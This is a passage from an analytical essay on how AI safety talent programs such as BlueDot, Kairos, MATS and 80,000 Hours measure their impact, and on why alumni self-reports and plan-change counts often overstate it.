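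Attendance at the eighth session was 67%, down from 71% in the March course, perhaps because BlueDot had added an extra week. Half of participants submitted a project, up from 36%, and judges rated 56% of the projects as high quality, up from 42%. So 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project, compared with 15% in March.

The increase in submissions is easier to trust than the increase in quality. BlueDot had introduced templates for proposals and write-ups, stopped moving people between groups for the project phase, and asked for more regular progress reports. These changes could plausibly have helped people finish. But BlueDot had also formally hired project judges for the first time, and they may have rated projects more generously than the staff, facilitators and other contacts who had judged earlier ones.

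Ratings are even harder to interpret. The session on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, had the highest-rated reading but also drew the most complaints, several of them from people who found the material too difficult. Good ratings are also weak evidence that participants will get jobs. In May 2025, BlueDot ran a bootcamp to help people get operations jobs at AI safety organisations. By 2 June, BlueDot Impact (2025) had reported that 86% of ratings were five stars, but it was too early to know who would be hired.

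BlueDot has since published mainly outcome totals. BlueDot Impact (2025) said it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 graduates, or one in five, now worked in "high-impact jobs". Unlike the 2022 analysis, this count doesn't subtract people who already had such jobs, and it covers biosecurity as well as AI. In a job advert from the same year, BlueDot said it planned to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles in 2025 alone.

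In November 2026, BlueDot Impact was still advertising that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months. This claim at least specifies a time period. But BlueDot now also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. If a grant-funded move counts as an impactful role, BlueDot can raise its conversion rate by funding its graduates' moves.

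The number of graduates is also uncertain. BlueDot Impact lists 400 participants in 2022 and 900 people trained in 2023 in its history of the organisation, but said in its review of 2023 that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022. A follow-up of a later cohort, done the same way as in 2022, would be more informative than any of these totals, but BlueDot Impact lists none among its recent blog posts.

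### What university groups count

Student groups rarely have anything like the 2022 analysis, and many count engagement instead. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports student groups focused on effective altruism, not specifically on AI safety. At a few universities, it aims for each group to have at least eight "highly engaged" members graduating each year by 2027, all taking significant actions motivated by the movement's principles. *A model for engagement growth in universities* uses the term roughly for people who dedicate most of their energy to the movement's causes. It argues that groups should try to produce more of these people, because a highly engaged minority has most of the impact.

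A student who spends every evening running the group could meet that definition without ever working on AI safety. A count of engaged members also doesn't show who would have become engaged anyway. CEA said in an earlier update, *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%*, that it was working with group leaders to measure how many people their programs had helped to become highly engaged over two school years. That is a better measure, but it relies on the leaders to judge their own influence.

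CEA also tracks its programs as a whole with a funnel. In *CEA is growing again*, Li, McCurdy and colleagues name tiers that run from "Exploring EA" to "Actualizing Impact". Zach and Oscar, CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, report that every tier grew by 20–25% in a year, against targets of 7.5–10%. Because all tiers grew at about the same rate, the ratios between them hardly changed. CEA was reaching more people at every level, but the totals don't show that a larger share of them were moving up.

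Georgia Tech's group counts active members and placements. It also judged its technical study groups by how many participants stayed. Only two of about 40 still worked with the group, and it closed the program. Closing it was probably sensible, as the organisers thought such a demanding curriculum needed more contact than they could provide. As a measure of impact, though, retention would count someone who had left for a job at an AI safety organisation as a failure.

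### Kairos's 80 people

Kairos has become the main supporter of university AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy closed its university group funding program and handed most of the AI safety groups over to Kairos. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for its next two years. It also reported that a "shallow retrospective" had found around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after participating in its programs.

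Kairos had an AI agent search for people in its historical program records who now worked in AI safety. Staff then checked each one and kept only those at organisations that met a fairly high standard. Kairos calls the resulting count of alumni in such jobs conservative. It probably is, because the checks would remove false matches but not recover people the agent had missed. The count can't be turned into a conversion rate because Kairos doesn't say how many people were in the records.

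Kairos believes that its own work is the main reason for a large fraction of the 80. It says that its programs reach people early, that many of the 80 had not taken part in any other AI safety program, and that surveys before and after its programs support this view. The second point rules out other programs as the cause for those people, but they could include someone who discovered AI safety alone, joined SPAR and would have found a job anyway. The surveys could be stronger evidence, but the announcement does not include their results.

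The $625,000 per person obtained by dividing $50 million by 80 is not what Kairos spends to bring someone into the field, because earlier, smaller budgets paid for the programs those people attended. The new money will fund larger programs and an incubator for new organisations. Kairos also does not say that the retrospective persuaded Coefficient Giving, which may have made its own unpublished assessment.

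Kairos once estimated that its most promising participants took one to three years to start having an impact. It now estimates 5 to 9 months, which is one reason it is expanding its support for student groups. The estimate covers only these participants, perhaps the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, its program for group organisers. Kairos has also had little time to observe most of its participants, because it began in mid-2024 and has grown fast. When it has followed a cohort for only nine months, it can have seen only the people who entered the field within that time, not those who will take three years.

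People may really be moving into AI safety work faster. Kairos describes some who dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs to do it. Kairos could test whether the speedup is real by comparing its cohorts at the same number of months after joining, including the people who haven't entered the field.

### Why student groups are hard to follow

The delay is longer for most students. Yixiong and Parv think that a good first-year undergraduate needs at least two years to gain enough technical skill for industry. In reply, an organiser at the University of Chicago estimated that a beginner needs three years or more to reach an organisation that does good research, and that a first research project with a student group can shorten this by about a year. Detecting that reduction would require tracking students for several years and knowing when they would have arrived without the project.

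By then, the organisers who taught them have usually graduated too. Yixiong and Parv urge groups to write handover guides and keep directories of contacts, mainly so that new organisers can carry on the work. An evaluator would need the same records, plus a list of who joined each year, with an address for each person that still works after graduation.

Groups also change whom they recruit. In 2025, Georgia Tech's organisers decided to focus less on training new undergraduates and more on graduate students, many of whom need only redirect their research. That autumn, undergraduates made up 45% of applicants to the technical fellowship but 31% of those accepted. The group described the year that followed as an outlier for placements. Better organising may be part of the reason, but admitting people closer to finishing their studies would raise the number placed within a year even if the teaching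 had no effect.

Counting members when they graduate, as CEA's target does, can miss those who drop out. The Chicago organiser knew of three students who had done so, and thought that those most serious about having an impact soon tended to drop out. Kairos's shared database could help to track them, but participants can opt out at any time, and those who have left the field have the least reason to stay in the database.

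## Alumni reports of what they would have done otherwise

Even thorough tracking of alumni can't show what they would have done without the program. The easiest way to find out is to ask them. Evaluators use the term "self-attribution" for a participant's own judgement of how much a program changed their path. The answers depend heavily on the wording of the question, and experiments in other fields give good reason to doubt many of them.

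### How the wording changes the answer

Programs mainly ask alumni four questions: whether something would have happened without the program, how likely it would have been, how much sooner it happened because of the program, and what they would have done instead. For example, a hypothetical software engineer has offers from two fellowships and writes a paper at the one she accepts. The paper would not exist without that fellowship. She estimates a 70% chance that she would be working in AI safety by now without it. In that case, she thinks she would have entered the field six months later, because the other fellowship started later. Depending on the question, the program can truthfully claim credit for a paper, 30% of a career, six months of work, or a switch from one fellowship to another.

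"Without us" is also ambiguous. At the start of its winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. One named a competing fellowship, then added that if that didn't exist either, they would be doing their PhD research. Of the fellows who answered, 37% expected to be doing alignment research anyway, most of them without a mentor, and 21% expected to be working at a tech company on something else. Because MATS asked at the start, these answers can't reflect how well the program later went. But they cover only that winter, and someone who would have spent it at a tech company might still have entered the field in the spring.

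Many surveys use a vaguer question, such as how much a program helped. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, studied a similar question in political surveys, where pollsters ask whether a piece of news made people more or less supportive of a policy. People often answered with how much they supported the policy, rather than how much the news had changed their view. Alumni who like their jobs could make the same substitution and report that the fellowship helped a great deal. Graham and Coppock found that people exaggerated the change much less when they first stated their current opinion. They recommend then asking what the person's opinion would have been if they had never heard the news. An alumni survey could likewise ask what people do now, and then what they would be doing if the program had rejected them.

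### What MATS alumni reported

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts and asked how the program had contributed to their publications. It reports that for 78% of respondents, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68% of the 72 respondents (about 49 people) had published any alignment research, so the 78% is presumably a share of that group, or about 38 people.

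MATS did not publish separate figures for "possibly" and "probably", and the difference matters a lot. Suppose "possibly" means a 30% chance that the work would not exist without MATS, and "probably" means an 80% chance. With one publication counted per person, MATS would be responsible for about 11 publications if all 38 people chose "possibly" and about 30 if they all chose "probably".

Smaller shares reported that MATS had sped up their publication, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. Another 8% said its quality was "much higher" because of MATS. Alumni could also choose "somewhat higher", but MATS left that answer out of its summary, even though its headline figure on whether the publication would have existed without MATS includes the weaker answer.

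The percentages add up to 110, so some people must have ticked more than one option, which can make the answers confusing. For example, MATS quotes a respondent to a similar question about other achievements who had organised two conferences. This person ticked that the conferences probably would not have happened otherwise, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. The last two answers contradict each other, but the first is compatible with either, since a person can be unsure whether something would have happened late or not at all. An evaluator who added up the ticks would count the same conferences three times.

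The question was also about a particular publication. A paper that grew out of a mentor's project would rarely exist without the program, but its author might have written a different one elsewhere. A publication also doesn't imply a career in the field, and the most common type was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. So we can't use the 78% to fill in the share of accepted applicants who would have entered the field anyway, which was the figure missing from the invented example.

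MATS asked about jobs as well. Among alumni who had got past a first interview, 8% said that MATS had not contributed to their progress. The most common contributions were better research or technical skills (49%) and achievements that employers could easily recognise (38%). In the 2025 survey, alumni again put skill first:

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
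| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections from MATS | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Alumni named skill at least as often as the résumé, connections or references individually, although the commentary accompanying these counts describes connections and the résumé as dominant and skill as named less often. That description would be right only if the résumé, connections and references were treated as one category, with a combined 75 mentions, some of which probably came from the same people. The counts also differ in reliability. A mentor or employer could confirm a reference, whereas people have to judge for themselves how much their skills improved and how much that helped.

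In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part in MATS without any stipend. MATS may still have made a difference to them, since they would have given up pay to attend. Their answer suggests that MATS could have paid some fellows less and used the money for extra places. It is harder to tell how far MATS could have cut stipends, because everyone who answered had accepted one and knew how valuable the program had turned out to be, while anyone who found the pay too low never became a fellow. People who are willing and able to work unpaid for months are also probably among those best placed to enter the field on their own, so some of the 30% may have needed MATS least.

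### The job-training experiments

The best test of whether participants can judge a program's effect comes from job training. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2006), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, used data from an experiment on the Job Training Partnership Act, then the main US federal training program for disadvantaged people. Between 1987 and 1989, the experimenters randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 sites to a group offered training or a control group, usually giving each applicant a two-thirds chance of an offer. Because assignment was random, the difference in the groups' later earnings is an unbiased estimate of the program's effect on earnings. About 18 months after assignment, interviewers asked people in the group offered training whether they had taken part and, if so, whether it had "helped you get a job or perform better on the job".

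More than 60% of every demographic group said yes, including those the program had not helped, as figures that Smith and colleagues presented in 2012 show:

| Group | Said the program helped | Estimated effect on earnings over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 22 and over | 65% | +$751 |
| Men aged 22 and over | 63% | +$538 |
| Women aged 16–21 | 72% | −$45 |
| Men aged 16–21 | 67% | −$777 |

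Only the estimate for adult women is clearly different from zero, and four groups are too few to establish a correlation, so Smith and colleagues went further in two ways. They first divided people by site, schooling, marital status and other characteristics, and estimated the effect within each subgroup. If people judge well, more of them should say yes in the subgroups that gained more. The number of significant correlations was about what chance would produce. This test could miss real insight if a few people in some subgroups gained a great deal and the rest gained nothing, because the average effect would be high but few people would have reason to say yes.

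The second method matched people by rank. It assumes that someone who earned more than 75% of the trained group would, if untrained, have earned more than 75% of the untrained group. It therefore estimates the program's effect on that person as the difference between the two groups' earnings at that rank. Adult women at ranks with larger estimated gains were more likely to say that the program had helped. Among adult men there was almost no relationship, and among young people it was negative. The lowest-ranked people had earned nothing in the 18 months and had an estimated effect of zero, but over half of them still said that the program had helped.

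The answers did follow a pattern, though. People were more likely to say yes if they had received classroom or on-the-job training, the most expensive services, than if they had only received help searching for a job. So were adults who earned more afterwards and people whose earnings had risen since they applied. Smith and colleagues conclude that people avoid the hard work of imagining their lives without the program and rely on simpler clues, such as how much they received and how well things have gone since. The second clue is particularly misleading in job training because people tend to enrol just after their earnings have fallen, and many people's earnings would have recovered anyway. AI safety alumni who compare their careers before and after a fellowship can likewise credit it with progress they would have made without it.

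More charitably, trainees may have been thinking about something the experiment did not measure, such as whether they enjoyed their work or would earn more in later years. The estimated effects were also imprecise, which would hide a weak relationship. Even so, an evaluator could not have used the answers to find out whether the program raised employment or earnings.

Smith and colleagues also found no consistent relationship in a second experiment, on National Supported Work, a more intensive and expensive program that served people such as former prisoners and long-term welfare recipients. Fellowships are more intensive than most job training too, but this may not make their effects easier to notice. In a third experiment, on Connecticut's Jobs First welfare reform, Smith and colleagues found a modest relationship, mainly among older participants, according to their book, *Are Participants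 Good Evaluators?* (2021). Participants in that survey rated how far they agreed that a time limit on benefits had made them go to work sooner than they otherwise would have. Smith and colleagues suspect that this wording helped because it concerned a specific action that people controlled.

The MATS questions closest to that wording are the ones about acceleration. A single modest result on welfare recipients is weak support for them, but there is even less support for asking alumni whether a program helped.

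### Hindsight, gratitude and the wish to look good

Some of the error comes from memory. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross took students who wanted a three-week study-skills class and randomly assigned them to the class or a waiting list. The class had no significant effect on grades, but the students who took it reported more improvement than those on the waiting list, mainly because they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. They apparently assumed that a class must help and adjusted their memories to fit. Ross later warned of a "conspiracy of ignorance", in which teachers and students both wrongly believe that a program works.

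Alumni asked what they would have done otherwise may also report what they were doing when they applied. Lam and Valencia (2019), in *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report*, had 81 graduate students in education rate their current research ability on a seven-point scale. Half of them, chosen at random, also rated what their ability would have been if they had never joined the university, and the other half rated what it was when they began. The averages were nearly the same, 3.10 and 3.17, although the students had been enrolled for about two and a half years on average. Lam and Valencia suspect that people who can't imagine the alternative report their starting point instead. The sample was small, and some students may have been right that they would have learned little about research elsewhere. But the same substitution would be a serious error in reports about careers. A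 fellow who was a software engineer when they applied might answer that they would still be one, even if they had been about to apply to three other programs.

Mueller and Gaus (2018), in *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions*, obtained better results. They ran 40 small randomised trials of a seven-minute video about organ donation, and asked viewers what their knowledge or attitudes would have been if they hadn't watched it. Effects estimated from these answers closely matched the randomised estimates, and viewers with more education were no more accurate than the rest. But nothing else had happened to the viewers in those seven minutes, so they could answer correctly by remembering their earlier state. People asked two years after a fellowship would have to account for the experience they gained, the people they met and the jobs that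 opened up in that time. Mueller and Gaus also cite earlier evidence that people judge effects on their behaviour less accurately than effects on their attitudes, because behaviour has so many causes.

They also list motives for giving a biased answer, including wanting to make a good impression and needing to justify the effort a program took. Gratitude is probably another motive at MATS, which gave alumni housing, mentors and friends, and which writes and reads the surveys itself. One alumnus called the program the most significant event of their life apart from reading a series of essays. That may be true, but someone who feels that way is unlikely to write that they would have been fine without it. The bias may not always favour the program, since some people would rather believe they succeeded on their own merits.

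Using staff's judgement instead of alumni's, as BlueDot partly did for its 2022 course, doesn't solve the problem. Lam and Valencia cite a study of drug-education programs for high-school students in which staff systematically overestimated the effect.

### When alumni's answers are informative

Participants still know things about their alternatives that an outside evaluator can't learn from public records. A LinkedIn profile doesn't show the job offers someone turned down or the other programs that rejected them. When MATS asked whether the program had made any outcome worse, one alumnus replied that without it they would have spent more time learning to code, and later about as much time on the theoretical research they did at MATS. Another thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their machine-learning job.

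A program's effect is much clearer in some cases than in others. If a physics student had never considered AI safety, came to a reading group because a friend was going, and now works in the field, their claim that the group mattered is plausible. A form from the first week on which the student described other plans would strengthen the claim. The 20 BlueDot students who had shown no earlier interest in an AI safety career are a weaker case, because they had chosen to apply for an AI safety course.

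Asking for a number at least removes the ambiguity of "possibly". Smith and colleagues propose asking participants for the percent chance that they would be employed today if they had not taken part. For a fellowship, the estimated effect on entry would be

share of alumni in the field − average stated chance of being in it anyway

In the invented example, an average answer of 65% would supply the missing figure. Smith and colleagues' second proposal is to ask people to imagine 100 similar applicants whose program was unexpectedly cancelled, and estimate how many would now have jobs. This makes it harder for people to dwell on their own story, but they may know little about the other 99.

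Two trials compared such beliefs with measured effects, with mixed results. McKenzie's *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* surveyed entrants to a business-plan competition whose winners received $50,000 on average. Those who had missed out were fairly accurate about how much winning would have raised their chance of running a firm. The winners, whose position resembles that of MATS alumni, overestimated how much it had helped them. The answers also didn't identify which groups had gained most. But in an African trial of cash grants and training for young people, Jakiela and her co-authors found that participants had "remarkably accurate beliefs" about the effects on what work they did. Answers given as percentages can therefore be used in a calculation but may still be wrong, and their average is safer to rely on than a ranking of who benefited most.

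An independent interviewer who keeps the answers from the program should reduce the pressure on alumni to be polite. The interviewer can also ask for facts to support an estimate, such as which other programs the person had applied to, whether any had accepted them, and how much longer they could have afforded to search. This won't correct a faulty memory, so programs should record plans and competing offers when people apply.

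An answer deserves more weight when it isn't what the person would be expected to say. Alumni who tell MATS that it made no difference have little reason to make this up, while those who credit it with everything may just be grateful. Programs could also compare the average answer with what rejected applicants went on to do. Suppose that fellows who barely got in put their chance of entering the field without the program at 40% on average, but 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed out entered anyway. The fellows would probably be overstating the program's effect by about 20 percentage points, and the program could correct for that when it surveyed later cohorts.

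## Plan-change measures in career advising

Career advising services can't easily report a placement rate, because some people change jobs years after a single conversation with an adviser, and many more only read articles or listen to a podcast. 80,000 Hours offers advising, articles and a podcast, and for years its main measure was the plan change, a shift in someone's career plans or job that an advising service attributes partly to its own work. It has redefined the measure several times, and in 2019 it concluded that it had been too optimistic about how many careers it was changing. Its counts include plan changes toward every problem it recommends working on, not only AI safety, although technical AI safety was already its largest focus by 2017.

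### Counting changes of plan

80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* reports that the organization had collected 107 "significant plan changes" by December 2013. A change qualified if someone's confidence in pursuing a career path, cause or next step had moved by at least 20%, the person attributed the shift to 80,000 Hours, and there was a plausible explanation of how it had happened. A student whose confidence in working on AI safety rose from 40% to 60% could count without having acted on it.

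80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* explains why staff gave up this definition. A 20% shift is hard to measure and doesn't match what most people mean by changing their plans. Going from 80% to 100% sure of an existing plan technically qualified, though staff never counted such cases. The definition also didn't distinguish causing a change from getting credit for it. Under the replacement, someone had to say that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change the career path they intended to pursue, in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. Switching from academia to politics counted, as did keeping the same job and giving away an extra 10% of income, but becoming more confident in an existing plan did not.

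The new definition was easier to apply, but it relied entirely on what people said about their intentions. 80,000 Hours knew this and left the question of what would have happened otherwise to a separate evaluation every year or two. The count also depended on who answered. For 80,000 Hours' *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015), staff promoted a survey for a month, offered a $200 prize, and received 218 responses, 85 of them "yes". By November 2016 the total had reached 1,854, according to 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* (2016).

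### Ratings and what they were worth

Many of those changes were small, so 80,000 Hours also rated each one and called the sum of the ratings "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". The possible ratings were originally 0.1, 1 and 10, and later 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. A rating depended on how likely the change was to have happened anyway and how much more good the person would do as a result. Staff aimed to set the ratings so that they would value one change rated 100 as much as ten changes rated 10.

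80,000 Hours also converted the ratings into "donor dollars", the extra donations that would be about as valuable as the change. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) puts an average rated-1 change at $7,000 and most rated-10 changes at about $100,000. For a rated-100 change, donors and researchers typically gave figures above $1 million. The table applies these values to the new changes that 80,000 Hours (2019) recorded in 2018.

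| Rating | What typically earned it | New in 2018 | Points | Value in donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pledge to give away 10% of income, or a 10% chance of making a rated-10 change | 487 | 487 | $3.4 million |
| 10 | A junior job at an effective altruism nonprofit, or starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety | 38 | 380 | $3.8 million |
| 100 | A promising job in a priority field, such as AI strategy research at OpenAI | 10 | 1,000 | at least $10 million |

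Ten of the 535 people, fewer than 2%, account for 54% of the points and about 58% of the money. Re-rating five of those ten as 10s would remove 450 points, almost as many as all 487 rated-1 changes contribute. (The total that 80,000 Hours reported for the year was lower, about 1,700, because it subtracted downgrades and counted only the increase when it raised an old rating.)

If the dollar figures are right, a rated-100 change is worth at least 140 rated-1 changes, not 100. 80,000 Hours agreed that the weights should be further apart, which would make the total depend even more on a few people. The $7,000 figure is uncertain because staff estimated it from a random sample of ten cases and applied it to 1,500.

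80,000 Hours only ever rated one plan change 1,000 under this system. In 2017 it valued that change, its most important, at $20 million, or 36% of the $55.8 million it attributed to everything it had done. Its range for the change ran from $700,000 to $60 million. With every other estimate fixed, the total could be anywhere from about $37 million to $96 million. The person had delivered only 38% of the $20 million by then, and the rest was a forecast.

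Yearly comparisons were also unstable. 80,000 Hours recorded fewer points in 2018 than in 2017, but the total would have risen by 31% if the 2017 plan change rated 1000 were excluded. Staff had estimated a 25–50% chance of finding another such case, so the fall was weak evidence that the advice had got worse.

### The target that 80,000 Hours dropped

In 2016, 80,000 Hours set out to triple its monthly rate of impact-adjusted plan changes within the year. It reached that goal in November, with about 150 a month (80,000 Hours, 2016). For 2017, it aimed to triple the total again and focus on rated-10 changes, but these aims conflicted. A rated-10 change took about two years after someone joined the newsletter, and many of the projects planned for the year were better at producing rated-1 changes. The scale was also still capped at 10, so the biggest successes added little to the total.

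80,000 Hours dropped its original target halfway through the year, aimed instead for 40 plan changes rated 10, and recorded 50. *Our mistakes* lists the unrealistic original target among the organization's errors, because staff could have foreseen the problems if they had thought longer about their plans and metrics.

Even the count of larger changes depended on how hard staff looked for them and how strictly they rated them. Staff found 11 and 13 changes rated 10 in two months of 2017 when they made an extra effort to look, compared with about seven in other months near the end of the year. In 2018 the number fell from 50 to 38, but staff had unintentionally become stricter and thought the new count was about 20% too low. Correcting for that gives about 47, which removes most of the fall.

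80,000 Hours also began recording cases in which it had made someone's career worse or the person had done harm. By the end of 2018 it had found five, compared with more than 2,000 positive changes. People put off by its advice would have had little reason to get in touch, so the true number is probably much higher.

### How much of the credit was deserved

The rated-100 group included people who had entered a field because of 80,000 Hours and people who had only entered it sooner. Cullen was planning a career in corporate, environmental or prison law when an adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions that led to an internship and a job offer. Cullen and 80,000 Hours both thought this path unlikely without the advice. Michael Page, who went on to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought him into such work two years sooner. Staff tried to account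 for this difference when they valued a case. They reduced the value by anywhere from less than 20% to more than 80%, so the
adjustment alone could change it more than fourfold.

Even when each group correctly estimates its counterfactual impact, the estimates can add up to more than the total change. In notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours gives the example of a person who gets 49 hours of help from one group and one hour from another, and who needed both to change career. Each group's counterfactual impact is the whole change, so the change is counted twice. If either group's help alone would have been enough, neither group has any counterfactual impact. 80,000 Hours knew that this was a poor way to divide funding but had found nothing better. Such overlap is common. In a 2022 survey of 80,000 Hours users, 59% of respondents said CEA had also influenced their career plans.

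The valuations also did not settle the question of displacement. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' 2017 review objected to leaving displacement out, saying that effective altruism organisations usually seemed to have several good candidates when hiring.

The most damaging evidence came from Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder now called Coefficient Giving. She contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some said it had played a much smaller role than the review claimed. Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours had overstated its impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two. When 80,000 Hours staff re-examined their cases, five changes rated 100 or more failed the new standard. The staff concluded that they had too readily believed people who credited them with a change of direction, especially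 people with ties to effective altruism, whom others in the community might have helped anyway.

A twofold error in the value of a plan change could change whether 80,000 Hours' benefits clearly exceeded its costs. By the end of 2018, it had spent $3.2 million and 27 years of staff time and recorded about 6,000 points. That is 0.45 staff-years and about $53,000 per 100 points, though 80,000 Hours gave the dollar figure as $45,000. It thought a typical plan change rated 100 added at least a year of work about as valuable as its own staff's, and concluded that the benefits were more than double the costs. If each change added only half a year, 80,000 Hours was roughly breaking even. Donors' valuations of $1 million to $3 million would still exceed the cost after halving, but 80,000 Hours had warned that they could be too high.

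### Peak years and the 30% test

80,000 Hours replaced the points in 2019 with two new measures. For the most important cases, which it calls "top plan changes", it estimates "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years". These are roughly the extra years of work that a change adds to a top problem, converted into years at the peak of a career. The estimate gives more weight to more valuable work and less to work further in the future. For example, if there is a 50% chance that advice brought someone into the field four years early, and each of those years is worth 0.6 of a peak year, the change scores 0.5 × 4 × 0.6, or 1.2. Someone who enters early also misses experience they would have gained elsewhere, which the old ratings did not properly take into account.

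The other measure, the "criteria-based plan change", was meant to cover more people and to be quicker and more consistent. In the 2022 user survey, a respondent met the criteria if they had taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours.

In its 2020 review, 80,000 Hours (2021) reported 188 criteria-based plan changes, the same number as in its 2015 announcement, which used a much looser definition. It added 12 top plan changes and removed one that no longer met the standard. It also lowered its estimate of plan changes per staff member for 2018–19 by 20% and raised its estimate for 2016–17.

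In the 2022 survey, 1,021 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, but only 266 of them met the criteria. Staff who read the responses judged 19 to be the most impressive cases of counterfactual impact and another 69 to be moderately impressive. Not all 266 changes depended on 80,000 Hours. If each were exactly at the 30% threshold, the expected number that did would be about 80. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the percentages are respondents' own guesses.

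The staff member who had run 80,000 Hours' impact evaluation considered peak years the closest the organisation had come to a single good metric, but described serious faults. The results arrive years late and take hundreds of hours to produce. They depend on judgement calls, and raters often disagree with each other and may change their own minds. Most of the results come from interviews by 80,000 Hours' own staff, whom people may want to please. The metric captures only a small part of the organisation's impact, and outsiders can't check the results because the case studies are private.

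80,000 Hours has sometimes used outside interviewers instead, but the privacy of the case studies is a harder problem to solve. It used to offer more detail to people considering donations of over $100,000, so large funders could scrutinise its claims but everyone else had to trust them. Cotra's follow-up suggests such access is worth having, since her questions uncovered errors that were not apparent from the published examples.

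### What 80,000 Hours measures now

After 2020, 80,000 Hours stopped leading with a plan-change total. Its review of 2021 and 2022 opened with engagement instead, reporting that podcast listening had doubled in two years and that job vacancy clicks and one-on-one calls had tripled (80,000 Hours, 2023). Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 gave separate "lead metrics" for most of its programs, such as hours of listening, website visits, and advising calls (80,000 Hours, 2025). These metrics are available immediately, but they only suggest that careers may change later.

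Counts of subscribers and calls can also be misleading. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on paid marketing in about two and a half years, and its newsletter list doubled between 2022 and 2024. The results had mostly met or exceeded its expectations until a 2025 impact analysis suggested that the advertisements were not attracting promising people cheaply enough. It decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. It also raised the bar for accepting advising applicants, which reduced the number of calls by about 20% but may have improved the program.

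Among the recent figures, hires are the closest equivalent to plan changes. 80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting service in 2023, sending employers lists of candidates for jobs, mostly in AI safety and governance. By mid-2025 the service had done 491 searches and knew of 24 placements on which it had some counterfactual effect, about one for every 20 searches. In the 15 hires already mentioned, all from 2025, the employer was not otherwise considering the candidate, and the candidate had not applied by another route.

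This is better evidence than a user's thanks because it concerns what the employer knew at the time. 80,000 Hours infers that these jobs would probably have gone unfilled, but the employers might have hired their next choice instead.

80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) relies more on information from employers. Staff surveyed 91 organisations about the job board and learned of around 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who came through the board made up about 21% of top candidates. Many of them might have seen the same vacancies elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' placement records also include fellowships such as MATS as well as jobs. For headhunting, 80,000 Hours now reports "strong new leads", meaning people a hiring manager contacted and hadn't previously known about. It had generated 647 of these leads, though several steps remain between a lead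 and a job.

### Similar measures elsewhere

Impact Academy, which ran a fellowship called Future Academy, adapted the old points system. Sebastian Schmidt, in *Description of primary metric*, explains that staff rate each fellow's expected career contribution at the start and end of the program, on a scale that runs from below 0 to 1,000. They then multiply the difference by the share of it they think the program caused:

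(score after − score before) × influence

In his example, Alice begins at 2 and ends at 10, after she starts applying for junior jobs in a priority field. Her 8-point gain contributes 0.8 points if the program's influence was 10% and 4 points if it was 50%.

Recording a score at the start is an improvement because the program can't claim credit for how promising its fellows already were. The influence figure is much weaker. Staff choose among 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, using their own judgement and the fellow's estimate, so choosing 0.5 instead of 0.1 multiplies the result by five. They also adjust the career scores for their impression of traits such as morality and reasoning quality, on which two raters could easily differ. Staff make the second rating when the program ends, so Alice gets her 10 before any employer has replied. Schmidt expects most of the impact to become visible only after a year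 or two.

Rechecking old cases catches some planned changes that never happened. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced workers move into more useful careers, estimated that it had supported more than 50 such transitions in 2025. While updating its figures, it removed a few transitions it had counted earlier because they had not happened. 80,000 Hours made similar corrections under its points system. In 2018, it downgraded seven old rated-10 changes and recorded 38 new ones.

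## Surveys of people already working in the field

Placement records, conversion counts and plan changes start with the people a program reached. A funder can also survey people who already do valuable work and ask what led them to it. Respondents can name influences that programs rarely record, such as friends, books and employers, and they all answer the same questions about every program. Coefficient Giving ran two large surveys of this kind, in 2020 (when it was called Open Philanthropy) and 2023.

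### What a share of workers can show

This design samples on the outcome, because only people who have reached it, or look likely to, can take part. To see what this leaves out, suppose that 100,000 graduates have the ability to work on AI safety and that 5,000 of them attended a university group.

| | Work in AI safety | Do other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a group | 250 | 4,750 | 5,000 |
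| Never attended one | 750 | 94,250 | 95,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

A survey of AI safety workers leaves out people who attended a group but didn't enter the field, so it can't measure the share of attendees who became workers. If 250 of 1,000 workers had attended a group, the survey would find 25%, whether those 250 came from 5,000 attendees or 50,000. The conversion rate would be 5% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

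Attendees are about six times as likely as the other graduates to work in the field, but students who already care about AI safety are also the most likely to attend, so neither percentage measures the groups' effect. If 200 of the 250 attendees who entered the field would have done so anyway, the groups added 50 people. In that case, they raised an attendee's chance of entering by one percentage point on average and made the field about 5% larger.

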